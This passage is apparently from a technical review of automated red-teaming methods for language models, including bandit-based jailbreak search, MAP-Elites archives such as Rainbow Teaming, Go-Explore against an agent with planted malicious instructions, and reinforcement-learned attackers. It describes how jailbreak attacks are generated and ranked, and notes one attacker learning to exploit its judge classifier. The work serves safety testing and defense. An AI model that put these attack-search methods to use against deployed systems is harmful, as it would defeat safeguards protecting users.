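The exploitative setting produced five times as many successes as random combination (4,500 against 876), but its successes covered only 22% more distinct queries. It used each successful query about four times on average, with different tactics. The exploratory setting had about a third as many successes as the exploitative one, but it succeeded with more distinct queries than either of the others, and its attacks were about as varied as those from random combination. The settings ranked the same way on both success rate and distinct queries against the other two targets, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B.

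The system more than doubled the success rate of random combination, as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports, but only in the exploitative setting. The exploratory setting raised the rate by 35% to 76%, depending on the target.

The exploratory result is good evidence that a search can lower the priority of what fails without losing variety. But it doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the experiment had no version that learned from successes alone. The choice of bandit algorithm seems to matter less. Replacing Thompson sampling with a UCB rule on Mistral-7B left the final success rate about the same.

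The system also scored well on HarmBench, with an ASR per goal of 93.4% on Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method. Help Net Security notes that this score allows up to 150 attempts per goal, that the bandit had already trained for 10,000 trials, and that the competing methods' figures come from earlier publications. The network did not learn during the HarmBench attempts, so its predictions were the same after 149 failures on a goal as before the first. The score therefore reflects only what it had learned in the earlier trials.

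### JailbreakSkill

Wen and colleagues combine a statistical ranking with a temporary ban. Their system, JailbreakSkill, has a library of 16 methods for rewriting a harmful request and ranks them by the UCB score above, with separate tallies for each category of harm. A method that keeps failing on fraud therefore moves down the ranking for fraud but not for other categories. The formula averages the judge's graded scores, so a partly compliant response counts for more than a flat refusal.

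In the first stage, the program works through the goals one at a time. It tries the highest-ranked method, updates the tallies, and moves to the highest-ranked method it hasn't yet used on that goal. It stops at the first success or after ten attempts. A method that fails on one goal can be tried again on later goals, but the failure stays in the tally for the whole category. If all ten attempts fail, the program stores the goal in a failure memory together with the prompts, responses and scores.

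Wen and colleagues compared the UCB ranking with trying the methods in random order, averaging over eight target models. AdvBench is a benchmark of 520 harmful requests.

| Order of methods | ASR per goal, AdvBench | ASR per goal, HarmBench | Mean queries per goal, AdvBench | Mean queries per goal, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB ranking | 72.0% | 68.1% | 4.14 | 4.63 |
| Random | 63.9% | 60.7% | 5.98 | 6.24 |

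Both versions try each method at most once per goal, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking fairly well. However, the random version's figures come from replaying stored results of earlier single-method tests, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

In the second stage, a language model reads the failed attempts stored in the failure memory for one category of harm, looks for a common pattern, and revises a method, combines several or invents a new one. The program keeps the resulting method if it solves at least one goal on which every method in the library had failed. On the five targets that went through this stage, average ASR per goal rose by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench.

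Some of that gain comes from making more attempts, because the second stage allows up to 20 more per unresolved goal. TAP, the tree search from the previous section, has no memory of failures on other goals. When Wen and colleagues raised its budget from 10 attempts to 30 on the same five targets, it gained about 12 points on AdvBench and 11 on HarmBench. Studying the failures may therefore add only a few points on average. The advantage looks much larger on GPT-5.4, where JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5% on AdvBench, while TAP rose only from 19.6% to 28.5%.

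### MemoAttack and the retirement of records

Another problem with running a tally for months is that the target may change and old entries crowd the memory. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, a system that stores reusable attack patterns, each with a record of how it has performed, and assigns each one of four states.

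- **Candidate** entries are new and on probation. The program promotes them if they do well and rejects them if they don't.
- **Active** entries form the main pool from which the program chooses.
- **Retired** entries were active or candidate entries whose results were weak or had declined. The program tries them only occasionally, and good results can make them active again.
- **Eliminated** entries no longer take part, and the program can delete them to free space.

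Solvers delete learned rules outright, whereas a retired entry keeps its record and can come back.

MemoAttack uses Thompson sampling with two Beta distributions per entry, one for how often the entry brings the target closer to compliance and one for how often it leads to full success. A failed attempt that made some progress therefore counts against the entry in only one of the two distributions. Both start at Beta(1, 1). To rank an entry, the program draws from each distribution, weights the draws at 0.55 and 0.45, and adds a bonus for how well the entry suits the current goal. It subtracts a fixed penalty if the entry is retired.

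In a run of 400 goals against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per goal fell from 19.74 over the first 50 goals to 10.92 over the last 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing memory. The evidence for this is thin, because they did only one run, in one order, and didn't test the same 400 goals without memory. The later goals may have been easier. They also describe a pool of only 300 goals for formal testing, which doesn't fit a run of 400. If some goals came up twice, that alone would have reduced the number of attempts needed for the later ones.

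The ablations are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version on the same 150 goals:

| Version | ASR per goal | Mean attempts on goals it solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full MemoAttack | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No changes of state | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Random choice of entries | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

When the system chose entries at random, it needed about as many attempts per solved goal as it did with no memory. Most of the saving came from choosing entries by their record of successes and failures. This result supports the statistical approach more directly than the fall in attempts over 400 goals does.

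The second row does not isolate the effect of retirement, because that version removed promotion, rejection, retirement, reactivation and elimination together, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any of them alone. Retirement seems to have played a small part, since it accounts for only 42 of the 476 changes of state logged over 232 goals. The rest were 80 promotions and 354 rejections of candidates, so no retired entry became active again. These results therefore do not show that reactivation helped.

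The rejections are also harsher than the statistical view justifies. The log lists 730 entries with at least one use, and 534 of them had exactly one. Only 196 entries had more, so at least 158 of the 354 rejected candidates had been used at most once. One failure takes an entry from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(1, 2), which still has a mean success rate of one third. The memory limit therefore caused many bans based on weak evidence. These bans are not always final, because the program may register a pattern as new if the attacker later proposes one that matches an eliminated entry.

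### Rare vulnerabilities

The main objection to using bandit algorithms in red-teaming is that they pursue the wrong goal. A gambler who wants the largest total payout should stop playing a machine that pays 1% of the time once another pays 20%. But a red team may care more about a weakness that appears in 1% of attempts, because it doesn't yet know about it, and it learns very little from the four-hundredth success through a known weakness. A bandit algorithm that counts every success equally will stop testing the rare weakness even if its estimates are perfectly accurate.

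The usual reply is that bandits never stop exploring. How much this helps depends on the exploration constant. Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts among 48 pairs of framing and language. One pair works 20% of the time, another works 1% of the time, and the rest never work. A UCB rule tends to even out the scores, which gives roughly the following split as long as the rare weakness stays hidden:

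| Rule | Attempts on the strong pair | Attempts on each other pair | Chance of missing the rare weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, *c* = 0.45 | 8,100 | 40 | 67% |
| UCB, *c* = 0.9 | 4,060 | 126 | 28% |
| Equal shares | 208 | 208 | 12% |

With the constant that Wen and colleagues use, the search would probably miss the rare weakness. Doubling the constant would make the search likely to find it, but would lose about half the successes on the strong pair. Doubling is better for a team that wants examples of every weakness rather than as many examples as possible, and giving each pair an equal share of the attempts would be better still.

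JailbreakSkill avoids part of the problem by stopping at the first success on each goal, so a strong method isn't credited repeatedly for solving the same goal. But it makes only ten attempts per goal with 16 methods, so when the ten highest-ranked methods fail, it never tries the other six in the first stage. Those six could include the only method that would have worked. When Wen and colleagues ran every method once on every goal, an average of 10.8 of the 16 methods per target solved at least one HarmBench goal that all the others missed. Some of those unique successes may be luck, since each method had only one attempt per goal.

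A method with poor average results can also work well on a particular model. Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 methods with the highest average success across their 15 targets. With the ten that remained, several bandit algorithms still reached about 50% success, compared with about 20% for random choice. A team that had deleted those ten for their poor averages could not have used them on the models where they worked.

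The Capital One experiments are the best evidence for the reply based on continued exploration. Against Mistral-7B, the average similarity between successful queries in the exploitative setting rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 at the end of the run. In the exploratory setting, it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. Even the exploitative setting did not abandon whole categories of harm. On Llama-3-70B, its successful queries covered a similar range of harms to those from the exploratory setting, though more of them were about medicine and health.

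However, these measures would not reveal the loss of a rare weakness. The researchers' clustering method required at least 15 successful queries per group, so a weakness that had produced only three or four would not have formed a group in either setting. Average similarity would also miss the loss, because a handful of unusual successes among thousands barely changes the average.

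## The case for spreading the search with an archive of attack types

Some researchers think a narrow search is a bigger danger than wasted attempts. They keep an archive with a slot for each kind of attack, and steer the search towards slots where it hasn't found a good attack yet. A kind of attack that keeps failing therefore gets more attempts, whereas a bandit algorithm would give it fewer.

Spreading the search might help find the rare weakness from the previous section, which a UCB rule would probably have missed. If the search stopped trying each pair of framing and language after its first success, it would soon finish with the strong pair and divide the rest of its 10,000 attempts among the other 47. Each would get about 213 attempts, and the chance of missing the rare weakness would fall to 12%. However, the search would collect one success from the strong pair instead of about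 1,600.

Dividing the search equally among attack types would work just as well in this example. An archive can do better only if successful attacks of one type help the search find attacks of another.

### Novelty search

The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them (mutations) and builds on the best. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which builds on whatever is least like anything seen before. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) defines the novelty of a behaviour *x* as its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

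ρ(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

If *k* is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the novelty is the mean distance, 0.3. Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, as *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out, so a distant neighbour counted for more.

Novelty search suits problems in which progress towards the goal is misleading. A robot that earns points for getting closer to the exit of a maze may drive into a dead end next to the exit and stay there. Novelty search instead rewards the robot for reaching new parts of the maze, which eventually include the exit. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that the method found good solutions faster and more consistently than ordinary evolution on two misleading robotics tasks.

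Novelty search can also keep an archive of past behaviours to avoid repeating them. A behaviour enters the archive if it is new enough, whether or not it solved the problem. The archive therefore includes failures, and each one makes similar behaviours less attractive to the search, somewhat as a tabu list does but without banning them outright.

Novelty alone would be a poor guide for a red team, because an attacker can produce endless new prompts that do no harm. The 2012 paper reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and that the hardest part is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them. With language models, it isn't obvious what to compare. If distance depends on the wording of the prompt, an attacker can score well with odd but harmless text. If it depends on the response, refusals are hard to tell apart.

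### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, searches for solutions that are both good and different from one another. The user chooses a few features and divides each into categories to form a grid. Each cell holds an elite, the best solution found so far with that cell's features. The program picks an elite at random, changes it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty or its elite has a lower score, the new solution takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the new solution.

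An attack therefore competes only with others in its category. A mediocre attack in a difficult category can stay in the archive alongside a much stronger one in an easy category, and the program can use either as a starting point.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming language models. Their main grid crosses ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, for a total of 100 cells. They first fill it with generated prompts. Each iteration then has five steps:

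1. **Choose an entry.** The program picks a prompt from the archive, with an equal chance for each. It might pick one about criminal planning that uses role play.
2. **Choose a target cell.** It picks a different cell to fill, for instance fraud with misspellings. Cells whose current prompts score badly are more likely to come up.
3. **Mutate.** A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program drops it.
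4. **Compare.** The target responds to the new prompt. A judge compares this response with the one that the target cell's current prompt produced, and decides which is more harmful. It votes several times and sees the two responses in both orders.
5. **Replace.** If the new prompt wins, it takes the cell. If it loses, the program discards it.

Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare responses because language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt has reached it, a better prompt can't score higher.

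They chose this approach because they expected that an attack that works for one category would need only small changes to work for another. An archive can do better than dividing the search equally among categories only if attacks found for one category help find attacks for others.

### What Rainbow Teaming found

The experiments date from 2024 and mostly used small open-weight models. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 classified the responses as safe or unsafe.

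These percentages are shares of the 100 prompts that were kept, excluding all discarded candidates, so they are not ASR per attempt or per goal. There may have been fewer than 2,000 discarded candidates if each iteration handled one prompt, or close to 100,000 if each handled a batch of up to 64.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether old prompts help the search find new ones by running one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B. In a separate search for trivia questions that the target would get wrong, the system filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91 when it reused earlier questions, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it didn't. This supports the claim that successes in one cell help in others.

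The same feature can fill the archive with near-copies, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt can fit many cells with minor changes. Removing the similarity check in step 3 raised the success rate to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording among the prompts, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Developers can use the finished archive for training. Fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B on twelve archives cut the success rate of prompts in three other archives from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the fine-tuned model still filled 39% of the archive with working prompts, so the training protected much better against the kinds of prompt already found than against a fresh search. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Meta used the method to evaluate and improve its Llama 3 models.

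### What the archive forgets

Rainbow Teaming keeps no record of losing candidates. The first prompt in a cell can stay in the archive even if it is weak, but the program discards any later candidate that fails to beat it, along with the response and the verdict. The parent prompt is still in the archive and the target cell still holds a weak prompt, so the program can try the same mutation again.

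Suppose the program makes 200 attempts to improve a cell that is hard to improve, with all 99 other prompts equally likely as parents and none of them changing. About 114 of those attempts will start from a parent that has already failed there. They may not repeat the same text, because the model that rewrites the prompts samples its words at random, but the archive contains no information about what to avoid.

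The archive also doesn't count attempts. A cell that has resisted 500 attempts looks the same as one that has resisted a single attempt, although the first is much better evidence that the target is safe there. This affects where the search goes next. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, give the formula they used for choosing the target cell when they reran the method. A cell whose prompt has score *f* gets the weight

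exp((1 − *f*) / *T*),

where *T* is 0.1. A cell at 0.5 is then about 55 times as likely to come up as a cell at 0.9. If one of their 110 cells were stuck at 0 while the others were at 0.9, it would receive about 99% of the attempts. A UCB score falls as failures accumulate, but this weight stays the same until some prompt wins the cell.

That persistence can uncover a rare weakness, but it wastes many attempts if the cell has none. In Toh and colleagues' experiments, the ten cells for child sexual exploitation never yielded a successful prompt, so the search probably kept returning to them.

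### What Ruby Teaming remembers

Ruby Teaming adds a memory to each cell, but this memory holds only prompts that won the cell, so losing candidates are still not recorded. When a new prompt wins, a language model writes a short critique of how well the prompt drew out a harmful response. The program stores the prompt and critique, and keeps the three most recent entries. The next time it tries to fill that cell, it gives these entries to the model that writes the new prompt.

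Some entries may describe failures in the ordinary sense, because a prompt wins by drawing a more harmful response than the previous one, even if both responses are harmless. The critique could then explain what went wrong, but only for a prompt that was an improvement.

Ruby Teaming filled 74% of the archive with prompts that worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, compared with 54% for the rerun of Rainbow Teaming. The archive holds 110 prompts, so the difference is 22, of which 13 came from two risk categories, privacy and specialized advice. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which they attributed mainly to using a model a tenth of the size to rewrite the prompts.

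They also varied the size of the memory:

| Entries per cell | Working share of the archive after 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 49% |

The gap between two entries and three is only about three prompts, and Toh and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The drop at four may be real, since a longer history takes up more of the prompt, or it may be chance. They did not test a memory of losing candidates, or one without critiques. These results therefore can't show whether remembering failures helps.

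### Keeping more prompts, or searching over strategies

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold multiple prompts. It generates 20 candidates per iteration, scores each one separately, and keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Against Ministral-8B, it collected 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. That is about half of the 20,000 candidates it generated over 1,000 iterations, and here too the rest went unrecorded.

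In the main comparison, RainbowPlus had a success rate of 95.55% on Ministral-8B, against 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. That result comes from one dataset of starting prompts and a variant of RainbowPlus that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. A higher success rate is expected when there are about 100 prompts per cell, on average, to choose from. The two systems had similar diversity scores, but Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score from the same one-per-cell selection, so the variety of the other 10,000 or so prompts is unknown.

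*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) made the search space much smaller. Its system evolves short descriptions of attacks, including their strategy and text encoding, and a template turns each description into a prompt. A mutation changes the strategy or the encoding, so people can see from the archive which strategies a model resists. The archive is a grid of 216 cells, formed from six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length.

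The search had a budget of about 900 prompts per model and filled 36 cells. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only ambiguous responses, all of which the judge scored 0.4. A new prompt has to score higher than the old one to replace it, so every prompt that entered the archive stayed there. When all attacks fail equally, an archive can keep the search broad but can't guide the choice of what to try next.

Mitra's comparison of models is preliminary. It used a fixed random state, a single placeholder request, and a judge based on refusal phrases. In a manual check of 50 responses, Mitra estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12%.

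### Who chooses the categories

The main objection to these methods is that they search only categories someone thought of beforehand. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of Rainbow Teaming, whose features and categories are fixed before the search begins.

A missing feature can also hide a weakness that the search has found. In the example with 2,400 combinations, a grid of topics and framings would have 80 cells, each covering 30 combinations of language and length. Suppose a weakness appears only in long conversations in Polish. The search may find it, but a more harmful response to a short English prompt with the same topic and framing will replace it in the archive.

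Some features also depend on one another. Mitra's prompts all contain the same request, so the strategy and the encoding largely determine the length. The search filled 36 cells, which is also the number of pairs of strategy and encoding, so many of the 180 empty cells may be impossible to fill.

Other researchers who use grids have similar reservations. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to models that grade reasoning, states that a five-by-five grid does not cover the space of written reasoning. *T-MAP* (2026), which describes an archive search for testing AI agents, treats the share of filled cells as an incomplete measure of diversity and separately compares the actions, wording and meaning of the 64 attacks in its archive.

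### Species instead of cells

A search can also form its categories as it runs. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group similar prompts into species and normally choose parents from within a species. There is no grid, so a new kind of prompt can start a new species.

They compared two measures of similarity: the distance between embeddings, and a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other (entailment). They also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. In the first, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member, the leader. In the second, it joins if it is close to a well-connected member, so a chain of small steps can link two very different prompts.

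Each version attacked Llama 3.1 8B 2,000 times in each of ten runs. The score is a moderation model's rating of how much illicit content the response contains, reduced by 15% if the response is a refusal.

| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median score of the 50 best prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 0.80 | 55 |
| Entailment | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
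| Entailment | Chain | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | None | 0.60 | None |

Chains look better than leaders, but the runs varied so much that the 95% intervals for the difference include zero on both measures. The best prompts became less diverse over time in every version.

The choice of similarity measure had a clearer effect on the species. With entailment and chains, nearly all grouped prompts ended up in one species. In an earlier test on 3,139 prompts, that version put 81% of grouped prompts in a species on the wrong topic, compared with 2% for embeddings and chains. Designers who avoid a grid still have to choose what counts as similar, and a bad choice can merge unrelated attacks without anyone noticing. Species also exist only for prompts the search has found, so they don't show what is missing the way a grid's empty cells do.

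This system makes more use of failed attacks than Rainbow Teaming does. It keeps every prompt it has evaluated and never tests the same text twice. It also stops choosing parents from a species after seven generations without improvement. Shelar and Desell did not test either feature separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

### Go-Explore and the meaning of "same state"

The question of what counts as the same also arises for agents, which act over several steps. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm first used on games. Go-Explore saves each new state it reaches in an archive, returns to states it has seldom visited, and tries new actions from there. The target was a GPT-4o-mini agent with tools for files, email, the web and running commands. The researchers had planted malicious instructions in some of the files.

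A rule called the state signature determines whether two states count as the same. The coarsest signature in the study recorded only the names of the tools the agent had used. An agent that refuses a request usually uses no tools, so almost all refusals get the same signature, and Bhatt and colleagues report that 96% of their attack intents fell into one cell. The most detailed signature also included the tools' inputs and outputs and the latest user messages. Each refused request could then count as a new state, and the algorithm could keep returning to it.

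Bhatt and colleagues report six verified attacks with the coarse signature and none with two finer ones, and they recommend simple signatures. But all six came from a single 150-second run with a filter for suspicious prompts switched on, and none of the 28 runs they list used a finer signature under those conditions. The runs with the most detailed signature lasted 90 seconds without the filter, and the intermediate signature isn't in the list. The difference could be due to the longer time, the filter or luck.

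Luck mattered a great deal in this study. Bhatt and colleagues repeated the 90-second runs with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and counted security alerts:

| Seed | Alerts, coarse signature | Alerts, most detailed signature |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 4.6 ± 6.0 |

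The detailed signature averages more alerts, but only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both signatures average exactly 1.75 alerts. Alerts are also a poor substitute for attacks, since the researchers estimate that 70 to 90% of alerts are false alarms. The researchers don't report how many attacks were verified in these ten runs.

The run with six attacks also used seed 42, as did 20 of the 28 runs overall. With the same seed and 180 seconds, an agent without any of the study's enhancements used no tools and found nothing. A fair test would give each signature the same time limit and filter, repeat the runs with many seeds, and count verified attacks. The study is a reason to choose a signature carefully, but it doesn't show which is better.

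Bhatt and colleagues also ran up to 100 copies of the search with different seeds and no filter. About 20 copies were enough to find four types of attack. Running 100 copies brought the total to 54 attacks but added no new types. Either there were only four types to find, or the copies kept finding the same four because each used a separate archive.

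## The case for training the attack generator on its failures

Rules, tallies and archives are stored outside the attacker, in files that the search program reads. A red team can instead train the attacker, which is a language model, with reinforcement learning. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that it becomes less likely to produce prompts like the ones that failed. On this view, an explicit record of failures is unnecessary because the attacker no longer tends to repeat them.

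### How one failure changes the attacker

The usual technique is called a policy gradient. For each prompt the attacker has written, the program calculates how to adjust every weight to make that prompt more likely. It then multiplies the adjustments by a number, normally the prompt's score minus a baseline such as the average score of several attempts at the same goal. If the number is negative, the prompt becomes less likely.

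Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train attackers this way at Microsoft. Their judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and the program divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, as in Tava's experiments. Take an attacker that picks one of eight framings, each with a probability of 12.5%, and makes four attempts with framings A to D:

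| Framing | Score | Score minus average | Advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.55 | +1.68 | 26.9% |
| B | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 10.8% |
| C | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 7.9% |
| D | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 7.9% |
| Each of the four untried framings | – | – | – | 11.6% |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by *e*^(advantage × 0.5), where 0.5 is the learning rate, and then rescaled so that the total is 100%.

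C and D are now less likely than the framings the attacker hasn't tried, because the program subtracts a baseline from each score. With raw scores, even a 0.1 would make a framing more likely, so C and D would become more likely than the untried framings. A score of 0 would have no effect. An attacker that gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure therefore learns directly from its failures only if the program subtracts a baseline.

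A real attack generator writes one word at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of framings. A training update changes the probability of each word given the words before it, so it also changes the probability of other prompts with similar wording.

### When every attempt fails

As in Tava's experiments, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, whether they all fail or all succeed.

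With yes-or-no verdicts, a group of *G* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* will all fail with probability

(1 − *p*)^*G*.

At a success rate of 10%, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. At 1%, the figures are 96% and 85%. These groups leave the attacker's weights unchanged, so it learns least about the goals on which it fails most. After 100 such groups of four, a tally would show 400 failures and a bandit algorithm would have switched to other options, but the attacker would be no different.

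Graded scores help because failed attempts then rarely tie. But dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores. If three attempts score 0 and the fourth scores 0.01, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1. A tiny quirk in the judge's scoring can therefore affect the attacker's training as much as a real success.

Another remedy is to reward something besides success. Bullwinkel and colleagues also score the prompt itself for coherence and for how well it follows the goal and the assigned strategy. When every attack fails, the attacker can still learn from differences in these scores. It then learns to write better-formed prompts, which is useful early in training but doesn't steer it away from the approach that failed.

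*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scheme from Nvidia with a similar side effect. The attacker gets a low reward if the program can't extract an attack from its output, a slightly higher one for a failed attack and a high one for a success. In a group with one unreadable output and three failed attacks, the failed attacks score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely.

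### Why rewarding success narrows the attacker

Attackers trained only to succeed tend to settle on a few attacks. The attacker in the 2022 experiment, for example, kept returning to the word "invisible". *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. First, repetition maximizes the reward. An attacker that always sends one attack with a 90% success rate earns more reward than one that alternates between ten attacks that each work 80% of the time. Second, the reward doesn't favour new attacks over old ones.

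The baseline can make this worse. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 90% of its attempts at some goal, then tries a new attack that works half the time. A success scores 0.1 above the average and a failure 0.9 below it. The new attack averages 0.4 below this baseline, so training suppresses it, even though a red team would want to know about it.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues borrowed a remedy from robotics and video games, where "curiosity" means a reward for reaching something new. They kept the reward for harmful responses and added two novelty rewards and a bonus for randomness. One novelty reward falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls as the prompt's embedding gets closer to those of earlier prompts.

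The comparison covers every prompt the attacker has written during training, including the failed ones. So this method does keep a record, and the attacker earns less reward for repeating a failure. The attacker never gets the record as input, so the record affects it only through the reward. Because the program adds the novelty rewards to the score for harm, a new kind of failure can still earn some reward, much as in novelty search.

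The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following models, it drew more toxic responses than an attacker trained without the novelty rewards, and its successful prompts were more varied. Hong and colleagues also tried it on LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developer had reported no toxic responses on a standard set of prompts. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier rated as toxic. Some of the published examples look more like classifier errors. One response, rated 94% likely to be toxic, said that becoming a doctor is not realistic for a language model.

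Hong and colleagues also tested simpler ways to get variety. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly helped, but much less than the full method, and the randomness bonus alone did little. They conclude that methods with a memory of earlier prompts cover a wider range of attacks than methods without one, which counts against the claim that changing the attacker's weights is enough.

### A threshold instead of a maximum

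In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point to two faults in the curiosity method. First, the attacker is still rewarded for raising the judge's score from 0.83 to 0.96, although a red team would count both responses as harmful. Second, the embedding-based novelty reward becomes less sensitive to repetition as prompts accumulate, because it uses the average similarity to all earlier prompts. Suppose an unusual prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 10,000 earlier prompts. If the attacker repeats it 100 times, its average similarity rises only to 0.109, so the hundredth copy gets nearly the same novelty reward as the first.

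DiveR-CT compares a new prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. After 16 copies, the average similarity is 1 and the novelty is gone. The program also stops maximizing harm and sets a threshold for it. In simplified form, the attacker's reward becomes

novelty − λ × (threshold − harm score).

The program raises λ while the average harm score is below the threshold and lowers it, at most to zero, while the average is above. As long as the attacker stays above the threshold, its training therefore puts less and less weight on eliciting more harmful responses and relatively more on variety.

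These are the results against a small GPT-2 model that follows instructions. Both measures of variety cover successful attacks only, and higher is better:

| Method | ASR per attempt | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Curiosity, less weight on harm | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 |
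| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.402 |

Most of the improvement came from having any novelty reward at all. DiveR-CT added a clear further gain in variety of wording but only a small one in variety of meaning. Allowing more failures increased variety only up to a point. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the share of failed attempts from 31% to 52% but barely increased either kind of variety.

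The threshold's advantage is clearer on harder targets. Against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B, the curiosity method's success rate dropped sharply because it gives harm a fixed weight, which the novelty rewards outweighed. DiveR-CT adjusts the weight during training, and it kept both a higher success rate and more variety.

Zhao and colleagues also rescored the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate fell much more for the attacker trained only for success than for DiveR-CT, which suggests that the former had partly learned to exploit the first classifier.

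### A new goal, then a new style

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took another route at OpenAI. They left the variety of topics to a separate language model, so that the attacker had to supply only variety of style. Training goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a large number of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. For a harmless goal, the question might be whether the response urges the user to exercise daily.
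2. The attacker gets a goal with a plain example of a request, and writes an attack.
3. The program tells the attacker whether the attack failed or succeeded and asks for a different one. It does this until the attacker has made five attempts, all of which stay in view.
4. Each attempt earns a reward for success. The first attempt also has to stay close to the example, and each later one has to differ in style from the attempts before it.

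To measure style, the program removes the part of each attack's embedding that reflects the goal. It then compares the attack with the most similar earlier attack, whether or not that one worked.

Hong and colleagues add the parts of the reward, whereas Beutel and colleagues multiply them, so an original failure earns very little, as does a success that copies an earlier one. Beutel and colleagues' attacker also receives the verdicts on its earlier attempts, so a failure can influence the next prompt directly as well as through training. However, the program rewards each attempt separately, so a failed attempt that reveals how to succeed next time gets no credit for it.

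In the jailbreak experiments, the target was GPT-4 Turbo and each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals. OpenAI's moderation model decided what counted as a success:

| Method | ASR per attempt | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt at a time | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
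| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, with the reward for style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each trained method's figures are averages over three runs. The curiosity method's success rate varied so much between runs (a spread of ±0.42) that its average is not very informative.

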